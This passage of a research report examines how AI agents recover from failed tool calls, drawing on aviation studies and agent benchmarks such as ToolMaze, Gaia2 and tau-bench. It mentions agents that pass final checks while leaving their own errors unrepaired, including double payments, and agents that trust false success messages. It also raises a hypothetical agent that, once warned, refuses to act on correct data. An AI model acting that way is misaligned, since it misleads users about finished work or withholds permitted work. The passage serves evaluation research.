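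## Whether warnings, training and larger models improve recovery

An agent can pass many recovery tests by following a fixed rule. If it retries whenever it reads "temporarily unavailable", it will recover from most transient faults without working out what has happened. To test whether an agent can work out what went wrong, testers should not warn it that a step may fail, and should include kinds of fault that appear in neither its instructions nor its training. Aviation researchers have run similar tests on people.

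### Pilots who know what is coming

Airline pilots rehearse emergencies in simulators, usually in a standard form. Steve Casner, a research psychologist at NASA, and the airline pilots Richard Geven and Kent Williams tested 18 working Boeing 747 pilots in a realistic simulator to see whether this practice helps when an emergency arises differently. According to *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015), a summary from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, all 18 responded correctly when the emergencies matched their training, but they often struggled or made critical errors when the same emergencies arose in unfamiliar ways.

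The emergencies were a stall, wind shear at low altitude and an engine failure on take-off. *A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress, startle, and surprise effects in the aviation context* adds that the pilots reacted more slowly when an event surprised them. They knew the procedures, so they struggled to recognise when to use them or to stay calm enough to do so. Physiological measurements might have helped to distinguish these two problems, but the experiment included none. Only the problem of recognition has an obvious counterpart in a language model.

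Casner's advice was to vary the drills "and sometimes take them by surprise". Dutch researchers later tried this with 20 airline pilots in a simulated twin-propeller light aircraft. Every pilot practised 14 short runs with a failed engine or a faulty rudder. Ten knew beforehand what would fail and repeated nearly identical runs. The other ten knew only that something would fail, and the side, timing and wind changed from run to run.

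All 20 pilots then flew a circuit at an unfamiliar airport. One engine gradually lost power, and later the rudder lost most of its effect. They had practised handling each problem but not landing with both. Nine of the ten with varied practice landed on the runway, compared with two of the ten with predictable practice.

During practice, the pilots with varied runs had generally taken longer to identify the fault, so judging the two programmes by practice results would have favoured the worse one. When the airspeed indicator gave false readings, a fault unrelated to their practice, the researchers found no reliable difference between the groups. With only ten pilots in each group, they could have missed a modest benefit. They also ran all the tests soon after the practice.

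### What a warning changes

Zhu and colleagues gave the ToolMaze agents two sets of instructions. The standard set tells the agent to complete every part of the request and does not mention faults. The other set warns that tools may fail or return unexpected data, and also gives advice on how to recover. It tells the agent to check whether each result makes sense, points out that different combinations of tools may do the same job, and says to stop and report if no approach can complete a required step. Its example of such a report also mentions a retry.

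The table shows success rates without and with this warning, as percentages rounded to whole numbers. The first column comes from nominal runs with the standard instructions.

| Model | No fault | Explicit transient | Explicit permanent | Silent transient | Silent permanent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77 | 49 → 76 | 27 → 40 | 6 → 28 | 6 → 25 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71 | 60 → 65 | 30 → 43 | 7 → 43 | 9 → 34 |
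| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 70 | 68 → 71 | 35 → 47 | 12 → 26 | 10 → 20 |
| GLM-5.1 | 76 | 60 → 66 | 33 → 37 | 8 → 15 | 9 → 17 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 57 | 37 → 44 | 23 → 25 | 10 → 9 | 7 → 9 |

With the warning, Claude and DeepSeek did about as well with explicit transient faults as with no faults. Every model in the table still did much worse with the other three kinds of fault than with no faults.

Claude's improvement from 49% to 76% is the clearest sign that a model can have an ability it does not use unprompted, since recovering from these faults only requires repeating a call, which Claude can obviously do. The results for silent faults also suggest this. Zhu and colleagues told the model that generated the silent faults to make them obvious to a reader, for example by listing two items beside a total of ten. Gemini succeeded in 7% of the runs with a silent transient fault without a warning and 43%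 with one, so it could detect many faults that it otherwise let pass.

Zhu and colleagues also calculate a combined score that averages success, recovery and efficiency. According to their table, the warning raised this score by 1.0 to 20.8 points across the nine models, although their text gives the smallest gain as 1.5. The smallest gains may be due to chance, since two sets of nominal runs by the same model differed by up to 3.5 points in success rate. The largest gains changed the ranking, with Claude rising from eighth to third and DeepSeek falling from first to fourth. Anyone publishing a ranking therefore needs to state what the agents were told about possible faults.

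The study used the warning only in runs with a fault, so it does not show how the warning affects an agent when nothing is wrong. An agent that has just read about corrupted data might check a correct stock figure three times, or refuse to act on it. The tester should give the same warning in runs without a fault and count the extra calls and unnecessary stops.

### Better at stopping or better at finding another route

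For explicit permanent faults, the warning looks less helpful when the tasks in which the agent should stop are counted separately from those with an alternative route. The right-hand column averages the three types of task with an alternative route.

| Model | Must stop | Another route exists |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6 → 21 | 34 → 46 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9 → 60 | 37 → 37 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 5 → 39 | 45 → 49 |
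| GLM-5.1 | 3 → 16 | 42 → 44 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 6 → 14 | 28 → 29 |

Gemini's entire gain came from tasks where it had to stop. Only Claude became much better at finding an alternative sequence of tools, and GPT-5.5 may have become worse at it. GPT-5.5's recovery rate rose from about 19% to 86% on tasks where it had to stop, but fell from 11% to 5% on tasks that required an alternative sequence. That fall is small enough to be chance, but it would also be expected if the instructions had taught the agent to give up after a permanent error.

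The wording of the standard instructions probably explains some of the improvement in stopping. They require the agent to complete every sub-task, without giving it permission to stop, so an agent that keeps going after a permanent fault could be following them. The new instructions add both a warning and permission to stop, and the experiment cannot separate their effects.

A tester could separate them by running each task with four sets of instructions:

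| Instructions | What an improvement over the first row would suggest |
|---|---|
| No mention of faults | – |
| "You may stop if the task is impossible" | The agent lacked permission |
| "A tool may fail" | The agent knew what to do but was not looking for faults |
| The full recovery manual | The agent needed one of the above, or needed to be told what to do |

If only the manual helps, the next step is to check whether the agent can handle a fault that the manual does not describe. The ToolMaze instructions are to look for missing fields and unreasonable values, and many of the silent faults are of those kinds. A stock figure that is plausible but a week old would be a better test of whether the agent can apply the advice more broadly.

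If a developer permanently includes a general warning in an agent's instructions, the warned score is the more relevant measure of the agent's performance. The unwarned score shows how much that performance depends on the developer remembering to include the warning.

### Training on failures

Zhu and colleagues cite two methods from 2026, PALADIN and Fission-GRPO, that aim to help agents recover better from failed tool calls. If training raises an agent's recovery rate on the faults it practised, the agent may have learned to diagnose those faults or memorised the responses.

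Each explicit error in ToolMaze carries a standard numerical code like those that web services return. Transient faults use codes such as 503 and 429, permanent faults use codes such as 404 and 410, and no code appears in both groups. An agent that had memorised which codes call for a retry could therefore always decide correctly whether to try again, without reading the rest of the message. It would still have to find another route after a permanent fault.

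Suppose a developer trains the laptop agent on runs in which courier A's tool returns "503: temporarily unavailable" and a retry succeeds. The agent might learn nothing more than "retry after 503". Five tests would show how far its training carries over:

| Test | What happens | Correct response | Does "retry after 503" work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practised fault | Courier A returns the same error | Retry | Yes |
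| New tool | The warehouse returns the same error | Retry | Yes |
| New wording | Courier A says its system will restart within a minute | Wait and retry | No |
| New meaning | Courier A returns "503: unavailable until Monday", but delivery is due on Thursday | Use another courier | No |
| New kind of fault | Courier A confirms a collection date in the past | Query the booking | No |

The test with a new meaning is especially useful because the script leads to the wrong action. Training could even lower the score on it, if the agent now retries where it would previously have read the message. The tester should run the agent on all five tests and on nominal runs, both before and after training, and report each result separately. A gain on only the first two tests is useful if the same faults recur in practice, but it does not show that the agent has become better at repairing plans in general.

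The pilots' results are a reason to expect this kind of uneven improvement. Varied practice helped them handle a combination of two problems they had met separately, but did not clearly help them with a false instrument reading. For an agent, varied practice would mean changing the tool, the wording and the correct response between training runs, so that no single cue predicts what to do.

Testers seldom know everything a model saw in training, and standard error codes are widely described on the public web. To get around this, testers can invent a code. In half of the runs, the courier's documentation could say that "R7" means a temporary overload, and in the other half that it means a closed district. No agent can have memorised the right response, because it depends on the documentation for that run.

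### Three studies of model size

A model's size is the number of its parameters, the values it learns in training. Zhu and colleagues plotted the results of six open models against their size and fitted a straight line to each measure. For every tenfold increase in size, nominal success rose by 17.85 points and the recovery rate by 4.88. They conclude that recovery is a distinct ability and not a by-product of making models larger.

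Six models from four developers are a small sample for such a conclusion. Three are Qwen models, which allows a comparison within one family. The Qwen models' recovery rates below are averages over the four kinds of fault, without the warning.

| Model | Parameters | Nominal success | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 27 billion | 42% | 29% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 35 billion | 42% | 29% |
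| Qwen3.5-397B | 397 billion | 42% | 30% |

Neither measure changed appreciably across the Qwen models, although the largest has almost 15 times as many parameters as the smallest. The steep line for nominal success therefore comes from the gap between the Qwen models and those of the other three developers, which may differ in training as much as in size. Even the order of size is debatable, because the largest Qwen model uses only about 17 billion of its parameters for each token, while the smallest uses all 27 billion.

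The recovery rate also had less room to rise. Silent faults make up half of the average, and these models recovered from them only about one time in ten. If the silent-fault rate stayed the same at every model size, a 4.88-point rise in the average would mean a rise of about 9.8 points for explicit faults. That is still slower than the growth in nominal success, but the gap is much smaller than the published ratio of 3.66 suggests.

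Iannillo and colleagues made a cleaner comparison, using two models from the same family with 20 billion and 120 billion parameters. They estimate that the larger model kept about one percentage point less of its fault-free score when tools failed. The 95% confidence interval runs from 39 points less to 37 points more, so a substantial benefit from size is still possible. The larger model finished 91.1% of the runs with faults, compared with 95.6% for the smaller one, though this difference could also be due to chance.

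Other features of the experiment make it hard to attribute either result to size. The larger model encountered an average of 4.6 faults per run, against 3.9 for the smaller one. It also wrote longer outputs, which had to fit into the same limited context window, the amount of text a model can take into account at once. Without faults, the two models scored almost equally on tasks that were easy for both, so size made little difference even then. In most runs with faults, every tool stayed broken, so a more capable model usually had no alternative to find.

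Wang and colleagues tested two sizes of Llama 3.1 and four of Qwen 2.5 on their database questions. Larger models generally answered more questions correctly, whether or not a function was blocked, but models of every size lost accuracy when the first function failed. One Qwen model of about 30 billion parameters did worse than a smaller one because it tended to ignore instructions about how to format its answers, a problem unrelated to recovery.

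Wang and colleagues report that resilience did not improve with model size, meaning that the larger models did not keep a greater share of their nominal accuracy than the smaller ones.

The same study also tested two models of the same size, Llama 3.1 and Llama 3.3, which both have 70 billion parameters. When a function failed, the newer Llama 3.3 answered far more questions correctly and kept a larger share of its nominal accuracy (61% against 55%). Size can't explain the improvement, which most likely came from a change in training. This is only one pair of models from 2024, but it shows that newer models can get better at recovery even if larger models don't.

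More recent results also vary widely between models of the same generation. In *SSCBench*, GPT-5.6 Luna almost never relied on a false success message, while GPT-5.6 Terra always did. Developers choosing a model for work in which tools fail should test each candidate, because neither size nor generation reliably predicts how a model will respond.

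## Whether existing agent benchmarks reward recovery

Developers usually compare agents on general benchmarks, not on purpose-built recovery tests like ToolMaze. Most of the benchmarks below accept any route to the right result, so critics go too far when they say that these benchmarks reward agents for following a workable script in a world where nothing breaks. Others argue that long, messy tasks contain so many obstacles that an agent can't finish them without recovering from some. But a final score doesn't show how much recovery the agent needed, and most attempts to measure this directly have tested something other than a blocked step.

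### What counts as a pass

| Benchmark | What the agent does | What earns a pass | Events during the run, apart from replies to the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench | Handles airline and retail customers | The final database matches a target | None |
| BFCL multi-turn | Works through a scripted series of requests | The final state matches a target | None |
| AppWorld | Uses personal apps | The database passes a set of tests | None |
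| SWE-bench | Fixes bugs in open-source software | The final outcome is correct | None |
| Terminal-Bench | Works in a command-line terminal | The task is complete | None |
| Gaia2 | Acts as an assistant on a simulated phone | Every change the agent makes matches a reference | Messages, cancellations, tool failures |

*Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) and a conference poster for the same benchmark, *GAIA2*, between them describe the first five as environments that change only when the agent acts. A step can still turn out to be impossible, but only if the obstacle was there from the start or the agent created it. For example, a courier would not start refusing bookings halfway through a task unless the agent caused it.

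None of the six benchmarks reports recovery separately from the final result. *SecondChance* (Dokme, Avsian and Heck, 2026) adds that BFCL, AppWorld and τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, don't record whether an error can be fixed or whether the agent told the user about it. AppWorld checks fully for unwanted side effects, and the other two check partly. Both teams were presenting their own benchmark, so they had a reason to stress what the others lack.

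A check on the final state doesn't require an agent to follow a fixed plan. If courier A refuses and the agent books courier B, the agent passes as long as the target state doesn't specify the courier. Stopping can also be correct. The grading instructions in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) make clear that an agent in τ-bench should refuse a cancellation that airline policy forbids. But the agent can read that rule in advance, so refusing is easier than discovering partway through a task that it can't be completed.

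### The case that long tasks already reward recovery

Suppose a task has *n* steps, each step meets an obstacle with probability *p*, and the agent recovers from an obstacle with probability *r*. If a single unresolved obstacle ruins the run, the chance of success is:

(1 − *p*(1 − *r*))<sup>*n*</sup>

If each step of a 50-step task has a one-in-ten chance of an obstacle, an agent that never recovers succeeds in about 0.5% of runs. If it recovers nine times out of ten, it succeeds in 61%. To reach 95%, it has to recover 99 times out of 100. Real obstacles aren't spread this evenly. However, *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026), a review of 27 papers, also finds that failures compound with task length.

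If this argument is right, a very high score on a long, messy benchmark is evidence of recovery. *StateM* (2026) reports 95.3% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, using software that records which phase of the task the agent has reached and which checks remain unresolved. After a restart, the agent can resume from that record and repeat recovery steps that a developer has prepared. These features are meant for runs in which something goes wrong, but the score doesn't show how much they contributed.

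The formula also shows the weakness of the argument. Success depends on *p*(1 − *r*), so an agent can score well by recovering from obstacles or by rarely meeting any. Here are two imaginary agents on tasks with 50 steps:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Steps that meet an obstacle | 10% | 1% |
| Obstacles the agent recovers from | 90% | 0% |
| Success rate | 61% | 61% |
| Success rate if faults block a further 5% of steps | 47% | 5% |

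A benchmark might rank two agents equally when one recovers well from failed steps and the other makes fewer malformed calls. The second agent would be nearly useless once its tools became less reliable. A rising score on long tasks could therefore come from better recovery, fewer mistakes, or both.

### Passing with the error still in place

Suppose one laptop reaches the employee on time and the agent passes. The courier may have accepted the first booking, or it may have refused once and the software around the model resent the request without showing the model an error. The agent may also have switched couriers, or booked two, one of which is still on its way to the warehouse.

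Dokme and colleagues measured how often agents pass a task while leaving an error unrepaired. They ran ten open models on tasks from τ²-bench, BFCL and AppWorld, and saved the state just after each error that the model had not yet repaired. Other models then continued the tasks from these 129 saved states. Some continued without help, while others received a notice that something was wrong, the location of the error, or a repair plan.

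On AppWorld, 84 of about 2,150 continuations passed the benchmark's own tests. In 40 of those, nearly half, the original error was still there at the end, and in some cases the user had paid twice. The tests did not catch these errors, even though AppWorld checks side effects more fully than the other two benchmarks.

The results on τ²-bench show the same problem for a single model. Qwen3.5-35B passed between 14 and 18 of the 38 tasks in every condition, but it corrected errors only when it had a repair plan. A run can also fail after the model corrects its error. Models with a repair plan corrected the error in 72 BFCL runs but left the task unfinished in 35 of those runs.

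These were the agents' own mistakes, and the tools had usually reported success, so the study provides little evidence about how agents respond to a refusal. It does show that a final check can fail to distinguish an agent that repaired the damage from one that ignored it. Real repairs were rare. GPT-6.1-sol, the best of the 12 models, fixed the error and met all the other requirements in 16% of runs without help and 27% with a plan. Some errors could not be fixed, but even for those that Dokme and colleagues had shown to be fixable, the best rate with a plan on τ²-bench and BFCL was 54%.

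### Adapting to events in Gaia2

Gaia2 comes closest to a general benchmark with recovery built in. Its 800 original scenarios involve email, chats, a calendar, shopping and cab rides, and 160 of them test adaptability. Those 160 all follow the same sequence:

1. The user gives the agent a task.
2. The agent carries it out and reports back.
3. Something happens as a result, such as a friend's reply or the cancellation of a ride.
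4. The agent revises its plan.

A cancelled ride is close to a blocked step, because the booking no longer has its intended effect. In one scenario, the agent arranges for the user and a friend to view a property, and the friend may ask for a different property or time. If the friend suggests another time, that is closer to a change in the request than to a blocked step.

The agent gets considerable help noticing that something has changed, which is the first part of recovery. By default, it receives notifications of new messages and cancellations. In the request, the user also tells the agent what it may do if such an event occurs, though not the exact steps. The scenarios also include misleading events that resemble the relevant one, added to make them harder.

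The table gives the percentage of scenarios that each of five tested models completed, out of a larger set of models tested. Execution scenarios require a series of changes in the right order, with no disturbance. "High" and "low" refer to how much reasoning the model does.

| Model | Execution | Adaptability | Noise | Ambiguity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | 69.2 | 40.4 | 35.4 | 51.9 |
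| Claude 4 Sonnet Thinking | 62.1 | 42.1 | 31.2 | 27.3 |
| GPT-5 (low) | 52.7 | 30.2 | 28.3 | 39.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39.2 | 17.5 | 20.4 | 18.1 |
| Kimi-K2 | 34.2 | 24.0 | 18.8 | 8.3 |

All five models date from 2025, so only the pattern in their scores is still useful. Gemini beat Kimi by 5 points on Execution but trailed it by 6.5 on Adaptability, which suggests that the two sets of scenarios measure partly different abilities. But the two sets contain different tasks, so subtracting one score from the other would not show how much the event lowered performance.

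The Adaptability score also depends on more than recovery, because in the standard setup the event occurs only if the agent has done the first part correctly. An agent that completes half the first parts and adapts in 80% of those cases scores 40%. So does an agent that completes 80% and adapts in half of those cases, although it is much worse at adapting.

### How Gaia2 can penalise a good recovery

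Gaia2's scoring program compares every change the agent makes with a reference list. Look-ups don't count, but the agent must call each tool that changes something exactly as many times as that tool appears in the list.

Froger and colleagues assume that each request has only one acceptable set of changes. If the reference sends a message through the Chats app and the agent uses the Messages app, the agent fails. An agent that puts a calendar event in the wrong place and then corrects it also fails under the matching rule, because it has made extra changes. In the laptop task, an agent that cancelled a duplicate courier would fail, and so would one that let both couriers come.

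Froger and colleagues mention safety as a reason to draw this distinction, and some mistakes do cause harm before the agent can correct them. But a single pass-or-fail score gives no credit for correcting a mistake. The criticism about scripted success is fair here, even though Gaia2 does more than the other five benchmarks to test how agents respond to change.

The program agreed with human labels on 98% of 450 runs. However, people had labelled those runs with the verdict they expected from the program, so we can learn little from this about whether the matching rule itself is fair.

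### Noise, impossible requests and a running clock

The Noise test takes 160 of the scenarios and adds random tool errors, changes to the inputs that tools require, and irrelevant events such as spam. Froger and colleagues also ran Claude 4 Sonnet at several noise levels:

| Noise level | Scenarios completed |
|---|---|
| None | 31.2% |
| Low | 35.0% |
| Medium (the standard setting) | 23.8% |
| High | 8.1% |

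The first row is a control run, which the main Gaia2 results lack. Medium noise lowered the score by 7.4 points. Some of that fall may be chance, since low noise apparently raised the score by 3.8, but the drop at high noise is too large to dismiss as chance. The Noise score also combines disturbances that call for different responses, so a low score doesn't show which ones the agent handled badly. An agent can retry after a random error, has to reread the tool's description after an input changes, and should ignore spam.

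The Ambiguity scenarios include impossible requests, such as one for an item that is out of stock, along with requests that are contradictory or have several valid answers. The agent should do the parts that are clear and then report the problem. Because the request has to include an instruction to report ambiguities, a good score shows that the agent can follow that instruction, but may overstate how often the agent would stop without it.

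In another set of scenarios, the simulated clock keeps running while the model thinks. GPT-5 (high) completed none of these, but it completed 34.4% when its thinking took no simulated time. Claude 4 Sonnet rose from 8.1% to 26.7%. The running clock in the proposed spacecraft test would also expose failures caused by slow thinking.

### High scores with mild faults

Rabanser and colleagues added faults to two existing benchmarks, τ-bench and GAIA. GAIA, which is separate from Gaia2, is a set of questions that require web browsing and work with files. They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. On τ-bench, they used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because an earlier review had found errors in the other 24.

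Their fault score divides accuracy with faults by accuracy without them, capped at 1. Most models scored close to 1. The researchers conclude that models handle technical failures gracefully but are sensitive to how a user words a request. An online table from the same project, Princeton's *Robustness on GAIA*, lists fault scores between 0.77 and 1.00 for 12 agents, eight of which scored 0.93 or above.

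These scores are weaker evidence of recovery than they look, because the faults were mild. The program triggers a fault on one call in five. According to the published pseudocode, it then retries the call itself up to three times before the agent sees an error. The retries succeed with probabilities of 30%, 50% and 70%, so all three fail 10.5% of the time (0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3). The agent would therefore see a fault on only 2.1% of its calls.

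A run of ten calls would contain no visible fault 81% of the time. An agent that gave up at the first error would still keep about 81% of its normal accuracy and score roughly 0.81, higher than the lowest-scoring agent in the Princeton table.

In the written description, unlike the pseudocode, the agent does the retrying. If so, agents saw many more errors, and their high scores show that they are good at retrying. Either way, every new call has a fresh chance of working, so no tool stays broken and the agent never has to find another way to do the task. Timeouts, server errors, rate limits and network failures make up 90% of the faults. The rest are incomplete, malformed or empty replies. No fault returns a plausible but wrong value.

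The score is also unstable for weak agents. One agent in the Princeton table has an accuracy of 22% and a fault score of 0.81, which on GAIA's 165 tasks is a difference of about seven correct answers. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that the faults they tested cover only some of the changes agents meet in practice, and they recommend benchmarks that let testers vary the environment and the fault rate.

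### Starting from a failed or interrupted run

Another way to reuse a benchmark is to start agents partway through a task. Letta, which makes software for long-running agents, did this in *Introducing Recovery-Bench* (2025). It had GPT-4o mini attempt tasks from Terminal-Bench, kept the runs that failed, and gave the half-finished work to five stronger models.

The models averaged 26.3% on the original benchmark and 11.2% when they started from a failed run. Claude 4 Sonnet had the highest original score, 34.8%, but ranked third at recovery, while GPT-5 ranked first at recovery despite an original score of only 20.2%. Letta concludes that recovery is a separate ability.

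The change in ranking supports this, although it involves only five models. The size of the drop is harder to interpret because, as with the robots' failure states, the tasks that GPT-4o mini failed are probably harder than average.

Letta also varied what it gave the models from the failed run. They did worst with the full record, better with a summary, and best with only the files and other changes the run had left behind. The earlier agent's mistaken reasoning may have misled them. If so, an agent that has just failed may also do better with a summary of its attempt than with the full record.

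*ContinuityBench* interrupts runs of τ-bench, AppWorld and Terminal-Bench, then resumes the same half-finished task. Unlike Letta, it compares each interrupted run with an uninterrupted baseline, and it keeps each benchmark's original scoring. With GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash, interruptions lowered average success by about a third, from 41.7% to 28.0%.

A summary alone led to better results than a summary with the full history in 11 of 18 comparisons. This points in the same direction as Letta's result but is weak evidence by itself, because if neither option were better, an option chosen in advance would still win at least 11 of the 18 about 24% of the time.

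Neither benchmark tests how an agent responds to a blocked step. Both require it to make sense of unfinished work, some of it wrong. When a courier refuses a booking, however, the agent still has its plan and an accurate record of its progress, and mainly has to deal with one action that no longer works. An agent could be good at picking up someone else's work and still keep resending a booking that will never go through.

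### The smallest useful change

The least expensive option is to search existing logs for tool errors and report the success rate separately for runs with and without one. This requires no new runs, but it would confuse recovery with difficulty, because agents probably make more errors on harder tasks. To avoid this, the tester has to cause the fault, which takes one extra run per task:

1. Collect several passing runs of each task, and find a tool that some of them used and others did not.
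2. Run the task again with that tool returning a permanent error, and log whether the agent calls it.
3. Score the result with the benchmark's usual check.
4. Beside the ordinary score, publish the number of runs that met the fault and the share of those that passed.

Runs that passed without the tool suggest that another route exists. This approach is the reverse of FeasiGen's method for making tasks impossible. As in the laptop task, the tester should still replay one of those runs from just after the error.

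Suppose 60 tasks in a benchmark have a suitable tool. An agent passes 45 of them normally and 30 with the tool blocked. It met the fault in 50 of the blocked runs and passed 22 of those, so the new figure is 44%. The other ten runs, eight of which passed, don't measure recovery because the agent never met the fault. The early-removal control is still needed to separate the agent's response to the error from the difficulty of the remaining route.

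This method may not suit many tasks. Rabanser and colleagues found that agents repeating a task tend to choose similar kinds of action and mostly vary the order. A tester may therefore need passing runs from several different agents to find a tool that is useful but not essential. The benchmark's usual check must also accept the other route, so Gaia2 is unsuitable whenever that route involves different changes.

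The change could be even smaller for Gaia2's Adaptability scenarios. The scoring program already scores the run after each part of a scenario, so the existing records should show how many runs reached the event and what share of those runs the agent then completed correctly.
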